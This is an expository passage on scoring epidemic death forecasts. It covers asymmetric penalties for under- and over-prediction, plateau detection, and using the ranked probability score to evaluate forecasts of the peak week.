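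Dautel and colleagues suggest penalising forecasts that are too low differently from those that are too high, since underestimating a peak has different consequences from overestimating it. If the penalty for each death below the true count were twice that for each death above it, forecasters should submit a number higher than the median, one that deaths have a two-in-three chance of staying below. Readers would need to know this, or they would mistake a cautious forecast for a central one. Dautel and colleagues also suggest testing whether models can detect a plateau, when deaths stop rising but stay high.

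None of these measures shows whether a forecaster's uncertainty about the peak date was reasonable. Dautel and colleagues could not test this because the public forecasts gave a separate range for each day. If a forecast gives a range of 400 to 700 deaths for each of the next four weeks, the peak could come in any of them. To allow this test, teams would have to submit whole possible curves, or a probability for each possible peak week. An evaluator could then apply the ranked probability score to the weeks in order, which would penalize a one-week miss less than a four-week miss. With a final category for a peak beyond the forecast period, a model that predicts no peak within that period would also receive a score.
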